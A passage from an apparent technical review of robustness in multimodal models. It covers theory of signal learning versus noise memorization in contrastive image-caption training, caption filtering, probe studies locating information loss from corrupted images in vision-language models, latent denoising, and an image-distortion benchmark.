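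Image-text training matches each image with its caption, while image-only training matches it with a copy that has the same signal and slightly altered noise. The network can recognize such a copy by its label or by its noise, and both lower the loss equally. Training with captions also lets the network rely on noise. A caption's noise is unrelated to the image's noise, but the two appear together in every pass through the data, so the network can memorize the combination.

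### The race between learning and memorizing

During training, the weights of a neuron remain a sum of their random starting values $w^{(0)}$, a multiple of the signal and multiples of the $n$ training images' noise vectors:

$$w=w^{(0)}+\gamma\,\frac{\mu}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,\frac{\xi_i}{\lVert\xi_i\rVert^2}.$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how much of the signal the neuron has learned, and $\rho_i$ how much of image $i$'s noise it has memorized. Both start at zero. They grow exponentially at first, because the more strongly a neuron responds to something, the larger its next update in that direction. Leaving out small corrections and a common factor, the growth rates for training on images alone are

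$$\text{signal: }\ \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{2},\qquad \text{noise: }\ \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}.$$

Repetition helps a neuron learn the signal, since half of all images carry it with the sign the neuron responds to and push the weights the same way. Each noise vector appears in only one of the $n$ images, and random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so memorizing one hardly helps with another. But a noise vector can be much longer than the signal, which speeds up memorization. The rate of learning the signal divided by the rate of memorizing a noise vector is $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2/2$. The neuron therefore memorizes noise faster than it learns the signal when $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is below about 2, and adding training images favors the signal.

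With captions, the update to an image neuron is proportional to the response of its partner in the caption encoder, and vice versa. Suppose the caption signal is $C$ times as strong as the image signal. If $a$ is the image neuron's response to its signal and $b$ the caption neuron's response to its own, they grow as

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{2}\,b,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=\frac{C^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{2}\,a .$$

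Both responses then grow at the rate $C\lVert\mu\rVert^2/2$, which is $C$ times the rate for images alone. The response to noise grows no faster than before, since Huang and colleagues assume the same noise level in both modalities. The ratio of the signal rate to the noise rate becomes $C\cdot n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2/2$, so a clear enough caption signal can make the response to signal outgrow the response to noise even when it would not with images alone.

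Since the growth is exponential, a moderate difference in rates produces a wide gap. By the time the winner is large enough to affect the loss, the loser is smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt n$. Further training brings the loss close to zero but leaves that gap in place.

### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems compare the two kinds of training on a downstream task. A linear classifier has to predict the labels of new images from the trained encoder's features. The new images have the same level of noise as the training images, and their signal may overlap only slightly with the original one. The main assumptions are that $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is of constant order, neither vanishing nor growing without limit as the dataset grows, and that the second modality's signal is at least 2.66 times as strong as the first's. The number of dimensions $d$ must also be at least of order $n^2$,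 and the starting weights and training steps must be small. Then, with probability at least $1-1/d$:

- Training on one modality reduces the training loss below any chosen level, but the error on the downstream task stays above a fixed constant.
- Training on two modalities reduces the training loss just as far, and the downstream error approaches zero as the problem grows.

In the proofs, "constant order" means a narrow range. The proof that noise dominates with one modality uses $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2\le 1.8$, and the proof that the signal dominates with two uses $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2\ge 1.7$. At the minimum advantage of 2.66, the proofs therefore establish the contrast on the same data only when $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is between 1.7 and 1.8. The range is probably this narrow because the bounds are cautious, since the growth rates themselves predict the same contrast over a wider range.

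The growth rates also show that the benefit of training with captions comes entirely from their cleaner signal. If $C=1$, training with captions is no faster than training on images alone. Huang and colleagues also attribute the benefit to the quality of the second modality and the cooperation between the two modalities.

The theory may underestimate training with images alone. It assumes that altered copies of an image keep nearly all the original noise, whereas practical methods crop and recolour images so that the network cannot match them by irrelevant details. Huang and colleagues argue that such alterations often leave the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged, but an alteration that replaced most of the noise would give the network much less to memorize.

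### Two experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with $d=2000$ dimensions, $n=100$ training examples and noise of standard deviation 1. The signal had a length of 5 in the first modality and 15 in the second. The growth rates in the table follow from the formulas above. Huang and colleagues measured the accuracies on new examples with a weaker signal, of length 2.

| Training | Signal growth | Noise growth | Test accuracy |
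|---|---|---|---|
| One modality | 12.5 | 20 | about 0.5 |
| Two modalities | 37.5 | 20 | nearly 1.0 |

With two possible labels, an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing, although the training loss fell quickly in both cases. The second theorem does not cover this experiment, because $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is 1.25, below 1.7, and the 2,000 dimensions are fewer than $n^2 = 10{,}000$. That makes the experiment better evidence for the race explanation, since the growth rates predict the outcome even where the proof does not apply.

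The second experiment used ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a misleading clue. In the training images, for example, a zero was red 77.5% of the time and a one was green equally often. The test images swapped these colours. Huang and colleagues also replaced 10% of the labels at random, so even a model that identified every digit correctly would score only around 90%. Training on images alone gave 88.43% accuracy on the training set but 12.68% on the test set, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Training with text gave 87.77% on the training set and 82.13% on the test set.

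This gap is less informative than it looks. Huang and colleagues did not use a real text encoder but assumed an ideal one that turns each caption into an exact code for the digit and the colour. The image encoder trained with these codes therefore received something close to the correct answer, unlike the encoder trained on images alone. Colour is also not noise as the theorems define it. It recurs across images and correlates with the label, so a network can learn it as a feature instead of memorizing it image by image.

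### The distance from a deployed model

The theory assumes that test images are as noisy as training images, so it cannot explain why CLIP does worse as noise severity rises or why its embeddings crowd together. It does suggest why an encoder may tolerate noise as strong as that in its training images. The encoder trained on two modalities responds roughly $\sqrt n$ times more strongly to a new image's signal than to its noise.

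A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, so if $d$ must be at least $n^2$, the theory also covers only training sets of up to about 390 such images, ignoring constants. CLIP trained on 400 million. Real encoders have many layers, and real images do not keep signal and noise in separate places. CLIP's training also has no labels for choosing non-matches, so if a batch has two photographs of dogs, each counts as a non-match for the other's caption. The theory is best read as showing that a cleaner modality can guide a noisier one, not as estimating how often this happens.

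### When the captions are the noisy side

The theory assumes text is the cleaner modality, but captions from the web are often poor. Because the loss treats the two modalities alike, their roles can be swapped, and a clear image can help the caption encoder learn its signal. By the same growth rates, though, the image encoder would do worse. Suppose $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is 6 for the images. If the images were used alone, their signal would grow three times as fast as their noise. Paired with captions whose signal is a quarter as strong, it would grow only 0.75 times as fast, and both encoders would mostly memorize noise. This case falls outside the theorems, but it suggests that poor captions could spoil training on good images.

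Huang and colleagues also assume that every caption at least has the right label. Many captions on the web belong to something else entirely. Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, analyse linear encoders trained on $n$ pairs of which only a fraction $\eta$ match. They prove that the error in recovering the shared features is proportional to

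$$\frac{1}{\eta\sqrt n}.$$

If a quarter of the pairs match, reaching the accuracy of a fully matched dataset takes 16 times as many pairs. Discarding every mismatch would reduce this to four times as many, so keeping mismatched pairs is worse than discarding them. On average, they contribute nothing to the estimated link between images and text, but they add random variation to it.

Nobody has a perfect list of mismatches, so the usual remedy is to train a first model on the noisy data, score each pair by the similarity of its embeddings, and train again on the pairs that score well. Pareek and colleagues prove that this filtering gives an error of order $1/\sqrt{\eta n}$ when $\eta$ is large, the same order as discarding every mismatch. When $\eta$ is small, the error no longer depends on $\eta$, provided that $n$ is at least of order $1/\eta^2$. Some wrongly paired captions happen to fit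 their images, and the filter keeps these as useful examples.

Captions can also be partly right. Sun, Zhang and colleagues, in *Contrastive Learning with Data Misalignment* (2025), give the example of a photograph of a blue Mercedes whose caption includes the asking price. In their theory, low-quality captions leave out some features of the image and add others that merely tend to occur with them. Neurons trained on such pairs mix the real feature with the spurious one, and the model then fails to classify new kinds of images. Random noise does much less harm. The encoders can learn clean features from well-matched pairs even when the noise has far more energy than the signal. This is probably because random noise differs from pair to pair, while a spurious detail recurs and pushes the weights the same way each time. Sun and colleagues prove that training succeeds if a captioning model trained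 on good pairs rewrites the captions and a filter keeps each new caption that fits its image better than the old one.

Omissions can be useful, however. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) gives a proof that, under mild assumptions, contrastive training keeps exactly the information that captions neither omit nor distort. An encoder could therefore learn to ignore a property such as image style if captions described it inconsistently. By the same logic, it would lose any detail that captions regularly leave out, including details a user might later ask about.

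Experiments support filtering, up to a point. *HQ-CLIP* (2025) notes that filtered subsets, typically 10–30% of the original data, produce better models than the full collections. In a more controlled test, *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) describes training the same CLIP model on CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images, and on subsets with the best-matched 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the pairs. Every subset, even the smallest, gave better results than the full data on SugarCrepe, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell a correct caption from a slightly altered one.

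Stricter filtering did not steadily improve the results, though, and the researchers chose the 70% subset for further work. They reason that a high similarity score for a whole pair does not guarantee that each phrase fits the image. This agrees with the distinction between mismatched and partly wrong captions, since a filter can remove a caption that belongs to another picture but may keep one that names the right car and adds a price. SugarCrepe alters only the captions, so these results do not show whether cleaner captions would also make CLIP more robust to image noise.

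## Where a vision-language model loses a corrupted image

A full VLM could lose information from a corrupted image in the encoder, the projector or the language model. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, tried to locate the loss by training probes at several points in the model.

They used photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard image collection, in 15 categories such as buses, cats and chairs. At each point they averaged the vectors $h_1,\dots,h_N$ that the model produces for an image, and trained a linear classifier on the average:

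$$\bar h=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i,\qquad \hat y=\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot\bar h+b_c).$$

Each probe learns a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for every category $c$ from 2,100 labelled photographs, while the VLM stays unchanged. One probe takes the encoder's output, one the projector's and one the language model's final vectors. Chandhok and colleagues also gave each model the 15 categories, asked it to name the central object and scored its written answer.

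A probe might learn the task from its training examples instead of revealing what the model's vectors contain. This is less likely with a linear probe, which can only weigh features that the vectors already contain. As a control, Chandhok and colleagues also retrained the probes on shuffled labels. On LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, these probes scored between 10.4% and 15.5%, not far above the 6.7% expected from guessing. This result is weaker evidence, because no classifier can predict random labels on new photographs.

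Chandhok and colleagues then applied seven corruptions: four types of noise, two types of blur, and snow. The table shows per cent accuracy on clean photographs before the arrow and average accuracy on corrupted ones after it.

| Model | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Language model probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 → 95.2 | 99.0 → 95.4 | 57.6 → 57.5 | 38.0 → 38.2 |
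| InstructBLIP | 98.0 → 95.3 | 98.6 → 95.9 | 95.0 → 90.5 | 70.0 → 69.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 → 90.8 | 95.8 → 89.3 | 91.0 → 87.7 | 90.2 → 87.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 97.3 → 89.7 | 96.6 → 88.2 | 94.1 → 87.3 | 94.1 → 87.3 |

### Robust answers or missing information

In all four models, the written answer lost less accuracy than the encoder probe. Chandhok and colleagues argue that the answers appear robust only because visual information transfers poorly to them, so damaging that information has little effect.

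BLIP-2's results fit this. The probe on its encoder was right on 98.0% of clean photographs, but the model's answers were right on only 38.0%. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training on instructions. Most of the model's errors therefore had little to do with image quality. Gaussian noise harmed the encoder more than any other corruption, yet the model answered correctly on 38.6% of photographs with that noise, slightly more than on clean ones.

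InstructBLIP, a version of BLIP-2 trained to follow instructions, only partly fits this pattern. Corruption lowered the accuracy of a probe on its language model's final vectors by 4.5 points and the accuracy of its answers by 0.5. The damage reached those vectors, but even before corruption, the answers missed much of the information in them. On corrupted photographs, the probe still found the right category 90.5% of the time, while the answers named it 69.5%.

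LLaVA-NeXT is an exception, because its main loss seems to occur in the encoder. Corruption lowered the encoder probe's accuracy by 7.6 points and answer accuracy by 6.8, so most of the loss carried through to the answers. The model's answers on corrupted photographs were right 87.3% of the time, within a point of the projector probe's 88.2%. The seven corruptions also rank in the same order by encoder accuracy as by answer accuracy, from snow (94.0% and 92.9%) to Gaussian noise (85.5% and 83.0%). Chandhok and colleagues call the projector the least robust stage in the LLaVA models, but its probe's accuracy fell only 0.8 points further than the encoder probe's in LLaVA-NeXT and 0.5 points further in LLaVA-1.5.

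LLaVA-1.5 lies in between. On clean photographs, the model answers 90.2% correctly and the projector probe 95.8%, a ratio of 94%. Corruption lowers the probe's accuracy to 89.3%. If the ratio stayed the same, the model's accuracy would fall to 84.1%, but it fell only to 87.4%. One explanation is that many of the photographs the probe gets wrong only after corruption are ones the model already got wrong when they were clean. That would support a milder version of Chandhok and colleagues' argument. Another is that the language model uses details that the probe misses, because it receives every patch vector and the probe receives only their average.

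Independent evidence indicates that the probes miss some details. In computer-generated scenes, LLaVA-1.5 correctly identified whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another 63.0% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the encoder probe. A language model without the image scored 25.6%, about chance, so the extra accuracy must have come from the image. By the data-processing inequality, the encoder's output must have contained position information that the probe could not recover. Averaging the patches probably hid it.

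Chandhok and colleagues do not specify whether they retrained the probes on corrupted photographs. If they trained them only on clean ones, part of the encoder's apparent loss of information could be a shift in its vectors, like the one that may contribute to variance collapse in CLIP, and retrained probes might recover some of that information. But LLaVA-NeXT's language model did little better than the probes with the same vectors, so even if the information was still there, the model failed to use it.

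### Errors that build up

Small losses at each stage could add up to a large one. If three stages each preserved 95% of the correct answers that reached them, only about 86% would remain. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* that errors build up this way. They tested 21 VLMs on images in which an object's position, size, orientation or surroundings changed. These changes are not noise, but they raise the same question of where a model loses information about an image.

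Fan and colleagues trained linear probes before and after the projector to classify objects into 90 categories and arrows into eight directions. In LLaVA-1.5, accuracy fell from 44.2% before the projector to 3.2% after it on objects, and from 82.6% to 11.7% on directions. They conclude that the projector irrecoverably loses information.

Their other results do not support so strong a conclusion. The linear probe's 11.7% accuracy is no better than guessing among eight directions, yet LLaVA-1.5's written answers gave the right direction 39.9% of the time when the arrow's position varied. The language model receives image information only through the projector, so the direction must have survived projection in a form the probe could not use. In Qwen2-VL, whose encoder was trained together with the language model, object accuracy rose from 44.6% before the projector to 65.9% after it. Since a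 projector cannot add information about the image, it must have made the existing information easier for a linear classifier to use.

*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of loss at the projector. In its tests, projection changed 40–60% of an image's nearest neighbours, the other images whose embeddings lie closest to it. That alone could be harmless rearrangement, but models also tended to struggle with questions about areas of an image where the encoder's patch vectors were poorly reconstructed from the projected ones.

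To test the language model separately, Fan and colleagues replaced the image with a grid of words. Qwen-2.5 then named the object correctly in at least 97% of scenes but gave the right coordinates in at most 5.5%. So even with perfect input, the language model contributes to errors about position, but much less to errors in naming objects.

When noise or blur was added to images in an easy recognition task, LLaVA-NeXT's loss of accuracy grew little from one stage to the next. The encoder probe kept 92% of its clean accuracy, the projector probe 91% and the written answer 93%.

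### Finer detail and newer models

Chandhok and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and recognizing a bus or a cat is easy. On clean photographs of 15 dog breeds, LLaVA-NeXT's projector probe scored 87.2%, but only 31.0% of its written answers were right. On such a task, the language model could be the main bottleneck even when the images are clean. Chandhok and colleagues did not test corrupted dog photographs.

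Newer models have a similar gap on fine detail. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs to copy a grid of coloured squares as a table of numbers, using a key that gave each colour a number. With three colours and a 12-by-12 grid, Qwen3-VL-8B got 35.0% of the squares right, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. A probe on its encoder got every square right even on a 32-by-32 grid. This probe kept the position of each patch, which a probe on averaged vectors does not. Part of the gap may come from having to write a long table, since the model's accuracy generally declined towards the right and bottom of the grid. The probe was also trained on the task, whereas the VLM was not.

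These grids were clean. The closest test of corruption on newer models comes from Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, who blurred the part of an image that a question asks about. Let $p(w)$ be the probability a model gives to $w$ as the first word of its answer, and $p_{\text{blur}}(w)$ the same probability after blurring. Zhang measures the change by

$$\mathrm{VSI}=\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{p_{\text{blur}}(w)},$$

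which is zero if blurring has no effect. A fall in the probability of "yes" from 90% to 80%, with "no" taking up the difference, gives about 0.04.

Zhang selected 83 examples on which Qwen3-VL-8B scored below 0.05, and tested six VLMs on them, including Qwen2.5-VL and both LLaVA models. Probes on the models' encoders told blurred from clean images with 72–79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Blurring changed the most likely first word in only 2–11% of cases. Zhang concludes that the encoders encode the blur but the language models often fail to use that information.

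This resembles Chandhok and colleagues' explanation, but the evidence for it is limited. The selection guaranteed that answers would rarely change for Qwen3-VL, but not for the other five models. More importantly, a probe that detects blur does not show that the blur removed anything the answer needed, since a robust model that still recognized a blurred dog would produce the same result. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL's error rate was 10.5% for the fifth of questions with the lowest VSI and 0% for the fifth with the highest. Nearly nine in ten of the insensitive answers were therefore correct, either because the object was still recognizable or because of a language prior.

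Blurring the whole image had a much larger effect. In a sample of 200, only 6% of Qwen3-VL's answers had a VSI below 0.05, compared with 41.5% when Zhang blurred just the relevant region. Ordinary corruptions usually cover the whole image, so they probably affect this model's answers in most cases.

The language model's internal representations can also change greatly while its answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors in the language model's final layer before and after they altered an image. Rotating the image changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer 12.2% of the time, but the vectors also moved when the answer stayed the same. The same happened in models from the Gemma 3 and LLaVA-OneVision families. Visual changes can therefore reach the final layer without changing the answer. This movement alone does not mean that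 information was lost, and Wani and colleagues do not trace it to a particular component.

Wani and colleagues also added noise confined to either fine detail or broad patterns of light and dark, and the two kinds changed answers about equally often. This is surprising if encoders average away most fine noise, and it suggests that real encoders do so less effectively than the best possible weighted sum would.

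### Denoising inside the model

If a language model fails to use information that survives corruption, training might teach it to do so. Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, add noise to the projected patch vectors during training, leaving the image itself clean. For a chosen patch vector $z_i$, the noisy version is

$$\tilde z_i=(1-\tau_i)\,z_i+\tau_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

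where $\epsilon_i$ is random noise and $\tau_i$ is a random number between 0 and 0.15. By default, the method adds noise to 10% of the vectors and replaces another 2% with a learned "mask" vector that contains nothing about the image. In LLaVA-1.5, with its 576 patches, this means about 58 noisy vectors and 12 masked ones. It prefers to add noise to the patches that the encoder treats as important and to mask less important ones, because recovering an important patch from nothing would be too hard.

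The language model then processes the damaged sequence. Halfway through its layers, a small decoder tries to recover the encoder's original vector $y_i$ for each damaged patch. If its estimate is $\hat y_i$, the recovery loss for that patch is

$$\left\lVert\frac{\hat y_i}{\lVert\hat y_i\rVert}-\frac{y_i}{\lVert y_i\rVert}\right\rVert^2=2-2\cos(\hat y_i,y_i).$$

Two more losses preserve the similarities between patches and keep each patch distinguishable from the others. Training combines all three with the usual loss for writing the correct answer. After training, Parikh and colleagues remove the decoder and the artificial noise, so the model runs as fast as before.

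The method improved the results of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL on all 11 benchmarks at the highest severity of each type of corruption tested (noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions). It also raised most scores on clean images, so the table compares the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from clean to very noisy images. GQA questions are about objects and their relations in photographs, and TextVQA questions are about text in photographs.

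| Model and benchmark | Ordinary training | With denoising | Reduction in the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, GQA | 61.9 → 57.4 (−4.5) | 63.5 → 60.4 (−3.1) | 31% |
| LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA | 46.1 → 35.0 (−11.1) | 46.7 → 36.5 (−10.2) | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, GQA | 60.2 → 47.3 (−12.9) | 64.6 → 53.7 (−10.9) | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, TextVQA | 81.8 → 34.1 (−47.7) | 83.7 → 36.5 (−47.2) | 1% |

The method leaves the encoder frozen, so it cannot restore information the encoder has lost. The smaller drops on GQA therefore suggest that ordinary training leaves some of the surviving information unused. Parikh and colleagues do not compare these scores with a no-image baseline, so better guessing could also explain part of the improvement. On TextVQA, the drop hardly changed for Qwen2.5-VL, which we would expect if heavy noise had destroyed small print in the pixels or the encoder, leaving little for the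 language model to recover.

Tests inside LLaVA-1.5 support the idea that latent denoising preserves visual information. On 5,000 clean ImageNet photographs, Parikh and colleagues classified each image by finding the 20 others with the most similar vectors. With ordinary training, accuracy dipped in the language model's early and middle layers. Latent denoising removed the dip, raising accuracy by up to 3.8 points there and by 2.4 points in the final layer. They did not repeat this test on corrupted photographs, so it does not show how much more information the method preserves from a noisy image.

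### Preference training

Developers often train VLMs further to favour answers that people or automated judges prefer. This could affect robustness, for example by making a model more willing to guess when an image is unclear. *Do Safety-Aligned Vision-Language Models Degrade Differently Under Common Image Corruptions?*, a CVPR 2026 workshop study by Mireku, Attah-Anyen and colleagues, compared four pairs of models before and after additional training. The study applied Gaussian noise, defocus blur, brightness changes and JPEG compression at three severities.

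Their main measure is the later model's error rate on corrupted images divided by the earlier model's. A ratio below 1 is meant to show that training improved robustness. Averaged over four benchmarks, the ratio was 0.64 for Qwen2-VL, 0.90 and 1.19 for two Gemma pairs, and 1.10 for InternVL2.5.

Like the unadjusted ImageNet-C score, this ratio mixes robustness with accuracy on clean images. On GQA, instruction training raised Qwen2-VL's clean accuracy from 30% to 80%. If corruption had affected neither version, the ratio would have been 20/70, or 0.29. The actual ratio was 0.54, which means the trained model's advantage shrank under corruption. However, neither figure is reliable, because this pair was tested on only ten images per benchmark.

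Only InternVL2.5 allows a clean comparison, because its two versions differ only in preference training. The ratio was 0.83 on GQA but 1.42 on MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark. Chance probably explains much of this variation, because Mireku and colleagues used 50 images per benchmark, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of about seven points. Under defocus blur on GQA, the version without preference training appeared to improve as the blur got worse, from 20% at severity 1 to 50% at severity 5.

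## Forty-nine image distortions on two benchmarks

Chandhok and colleagues traced seven corruptions through older models on an easy recognition task. The VLM-RobustBench benchmark, by Saxena and colleagues, measures only the final answers but covers many more distortions. It extends ImageNet-C's set of distortions with flips, rotations, colour changes, covered areas, overlaid text and changes of resolution. Of its 49 distortions, 42 come at three severities (mild, medium and strong) and seven are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings.

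The images come from two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench questions are mostly about what a picture shows, while MMMU-Pro questions require more reasoning. Saxena and colleagues used a fifth of each set and left the wording of the questions unchanged.

The version that Saxena and colleagues presented at ICML 2026 covers 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. It reports an average loss of about 8 points on MMBench under mild glass blur, and losses of up to 34 points under the worst distortions. Their March preprint reports the same two figures for 11 open models and is the source of all the more detailed numbers. Its averages cover the nine models that answer with a single letter, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The other two reason at length before answering.

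### Visual gain and relative corruption error

Visual gain (VG) is the accuracy that the image adds. Relative corruption error (RCE) is the share of that gain that a distortion removes. If $A$ stands for accuracy,

$$\mathrm{VG}=A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{no image}},\qquad \mathrm{RCE}=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{distorted}}}{\mathrm{VG}}\times 100\%.$$

At an RCE of 100%, the model does no better than it would without an image, and above 100% it does worse. The table gives a worked example for the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with accuracies in per cent.

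| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 88.4 | 31.5 |
| No image | 40.2 | 24.4 |
| Visual gain | 48.2 | 7.1 |
| Largest drop | 26.3 | 7.4 |
| RCE of the largest drop | 55% | 104% |

The drop on MMBench is more than three times as large as the drop on MMMU-Pro, but it leaves nearly half of the image's contribution intact. On MMMU-Pro, strong upsampling and strong elastic distortion each removed slightly more than the image had contributed. Saxena and colleagues call these two distortions truly adversarial.

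That conclusion depends on a difference of one question. The preprint reports a sample of 532 MMMU-Pro questions, but its scores and drops are multiples of about 0.31 points, which corresponds to 324 questions. If the sample was 324 questions, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 102 correctly with clean images, 79 without images and 78 with distorted images.

The visual gain is uncertain too. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports a larger test of GLM-5.3, a language model that received image input through a newly trained projector. On 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions, it scored 62.89% with images and 41.85% without, a gain of 21.04 points (95% confidence interval 18.50 to 23.64). Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a similar comparison on 324 questions would have a margin of about 6 points either way. Qwen3-VL-4B's true gain could then be anywhere from about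 1 to 13 points. RCE divides by this gain, so the model's RCE on MMMU-Pro is hard to interpret. RCE is much more reliable on MMBench, where every model gained at least 43 points from the images.

A single score of around 35% on 324 questions has a standard error of 2.6 points (it would be 2.1 with 532 questions). Drops are more precise than that, because each model answers the same questions in every setting and most of its answers stay the same. Let $h$ be the share of questions that a distortion turns from right to wrong, and $g$ the share it turns from wrong to right. The drop and its standard error over $n$ questions are

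$$\Delta=h-g,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{h+g-(h-g)^2}{n}}.$$

On MMMU-Pro, strong distortions turned an average of 4.5% of answers from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, so a typical drop is 1.7 points, with a standard error of 1.5. On MMBench, they turned 6.3% of 869 answers from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right, a drop of 4.5 points with a standard error of 1. For any one model, chance could easily explain a two-point difference between settings on MMMU-Pro, but it is very unlikely to explain an eight-point drop on MMBench.

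### Which distortions do the damage

Most mild distortions do almost no harm. At the mild setting, 304 of the 378 combinations of nine models and 42 distortions (80%) lowered the MMBench score by a point or less. At the strong setting, only 25% had so small an effect, and 10% lowered the score by more than ten points. The table gives the average drop on MMBench for some distortions. A few values combine figures that the preprint lists separately for each model family.

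| Distortion | Severity | Average drop, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | strong | 30.7 |
| Elastic distortion, which warps the picture unevenly | strong | 25.3 |
| Zoom blur, as if the camera zoomed during the exposure | strong | 11.7 |
| Vertical flip | on/off | 10.3 |
| Colour inversion, as in a photographic negative | on/off | 10.1 |
| Shot noise, the grain of a very dark photograph | strong | 8.5 |
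| Glass blur, as if seen through textured glass | mild | 8.1 |
| Glass blur | strong | 5.7 |
| Solarizing, which inverts only the brightest areas | mild | 5.6 |
| Darkening to a tenth of the original brightness | strong | 1.6 |

As their main example that severity does not predict difficulty, Saxena and colleagues contrast mild glass blur with strong darkening. The figure for darkening is uncertain, because another part of the preprint gives a drop of 4.0 points for the Qwen models alone. However, darkening turned only 4.2% of answers from right to wrong across the nine models, and the drop in accuracy cannot exceed that share. Darkening therefore lowers accuracy by at most about half as much as mild glass blur does, possibly because it leaves every edge in place.

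Within a single type of distortion, severity is a better guide to how far scores drop. The average rank correlation between severity and drop was 0.71 on MMBench but only 0.34 on MMMU-Pro, where a stronger setting did less harm than a weaker one in 56% of cases. Saxena and colleagues argue that these reversals reflect true model behaviour because they fixed the random seeds. But a fixed seed only makes a result repeatable, and another sample of questions could still have put the scores in a different order. If a distortion had no effect, its scores at the three severity levels would fall in random order, and five of the six possible orders would count as reversals. Since most distortions barely affect scores on MMMU-Pro, many reversals there are probably due to chance.

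### What upsampling and glass blur change

Upsampling produced the largest drops and is also the hardest distortion to interpret. The preprint's list of parameters gives scale factors of 1.5, 3 and 6 and the word "interpolation". Enlarging an image by interpolation adds new pixels between the old ones and removes nothing. Gemma 3 also resizes images to a fixed size before encoding them, so its encoder should receive much the same input from an image enlarged six times as from the original, yet the model lost 32.1 points.

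Lost resolution doesn't explain this either. Downsampling to a scale of 0.15 removes about as much detail as shrinking an image sixfold, yet it lowered Gemma 3's score by only 8.8 points and the Qwen models' by 4.9. More likely, the benchmark's code enlarges the image and then crops it to its original size, which at a scale of 6 would leave less than 3% of the picture. If so, the benchmark's largest drops came from removing the parts of the picture that the questions were about.

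Models lost more than ten points on MMBench in 58 cases, and Saxena and colleagues attribute 38 of these (65.5%) to distortions that resample an image or change its geometry. Upsampling alone accounts for 18 of those 38, since all nine models lost more than ten points at both the medium and the strong setting. Without upsampling, the share is 20 out of 40. That is still high, because only eight of the remaining 48 distortions belong to this group, but it is weaker evidence that resampling is the main danger.

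The average drop from glass blur falls from 8.1 to 5.7 points as severity rises, which may reflect how the benchmark sets severity rather than a peculiarity of VLMs. Glass blur usually moves each pixel a small random distance and then smooths the result. The preprint lists only one parameter for it, the width of the smoothing, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3. If the random movement stays the same, the mild setting leaves the scrambled pixels nearly untouched, while the strong setting averages them with their neighbours and so cancels some of the scrambling.

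### The patch explanation

Saxena and colleagues conclude that current VLMs are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suggest that the cause lies in the Vision Transformer's patches. The encoder learns what patches of ordinary photographs look like. Glass blur and elastic distortion rearrange the pixels within a patch, so the patch's vector may no longer match anything the later layers have learned to interpret. Changing the brightness or adding a little noise leaves the pixels in place. They did not test this directly, for example by comparing encoders with different patch sizes or by measuring how far each distortion moves the patch vectors.

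Rotating an image by 30 degrees changes the contents of every patch, but rotation is not among the five most harmful strong distortions on MMBench for any of the nine models. For Qwen3-VL-30B, it lowers the score by at most 5.7 points. This is compatible with the hypothesis, since a rotated edge is still a clean edge of a kind that photographs contain. Colour inversion is harder to explain, because it moves no pixels but lowers the score by 10.1 points. Solarizing, the second most harmful mild distortion, doesn't move pixels either. Part of the damage from these two may come from questions about colour, for which the answer marked correct no longer fits the image.

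The apparent tolerance of noise also depends on how much noise the benchmark adds. Its strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. The shot noise is much stronger. If its "scale" of 5 has the usual meaning, a white pixel records an average of five light particles, and the noise in a mid-grey area has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2.5}}{5}\approx 0.32 .$$

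This noise lowered scores by an average of 5.1 points for the Qwen models, 5.6 for Molmo2, 12.4 for InternVL3.5 and 12.9 for Gemma 3. Heavy grain can therefore reduce scores more than mild glass blur, and the size of the drop varies widely by model family. Strong JPEG compression was nearly harmless, lowering scores by 0.3 points for the Qwen models and 0.6 for InternVL3.5.

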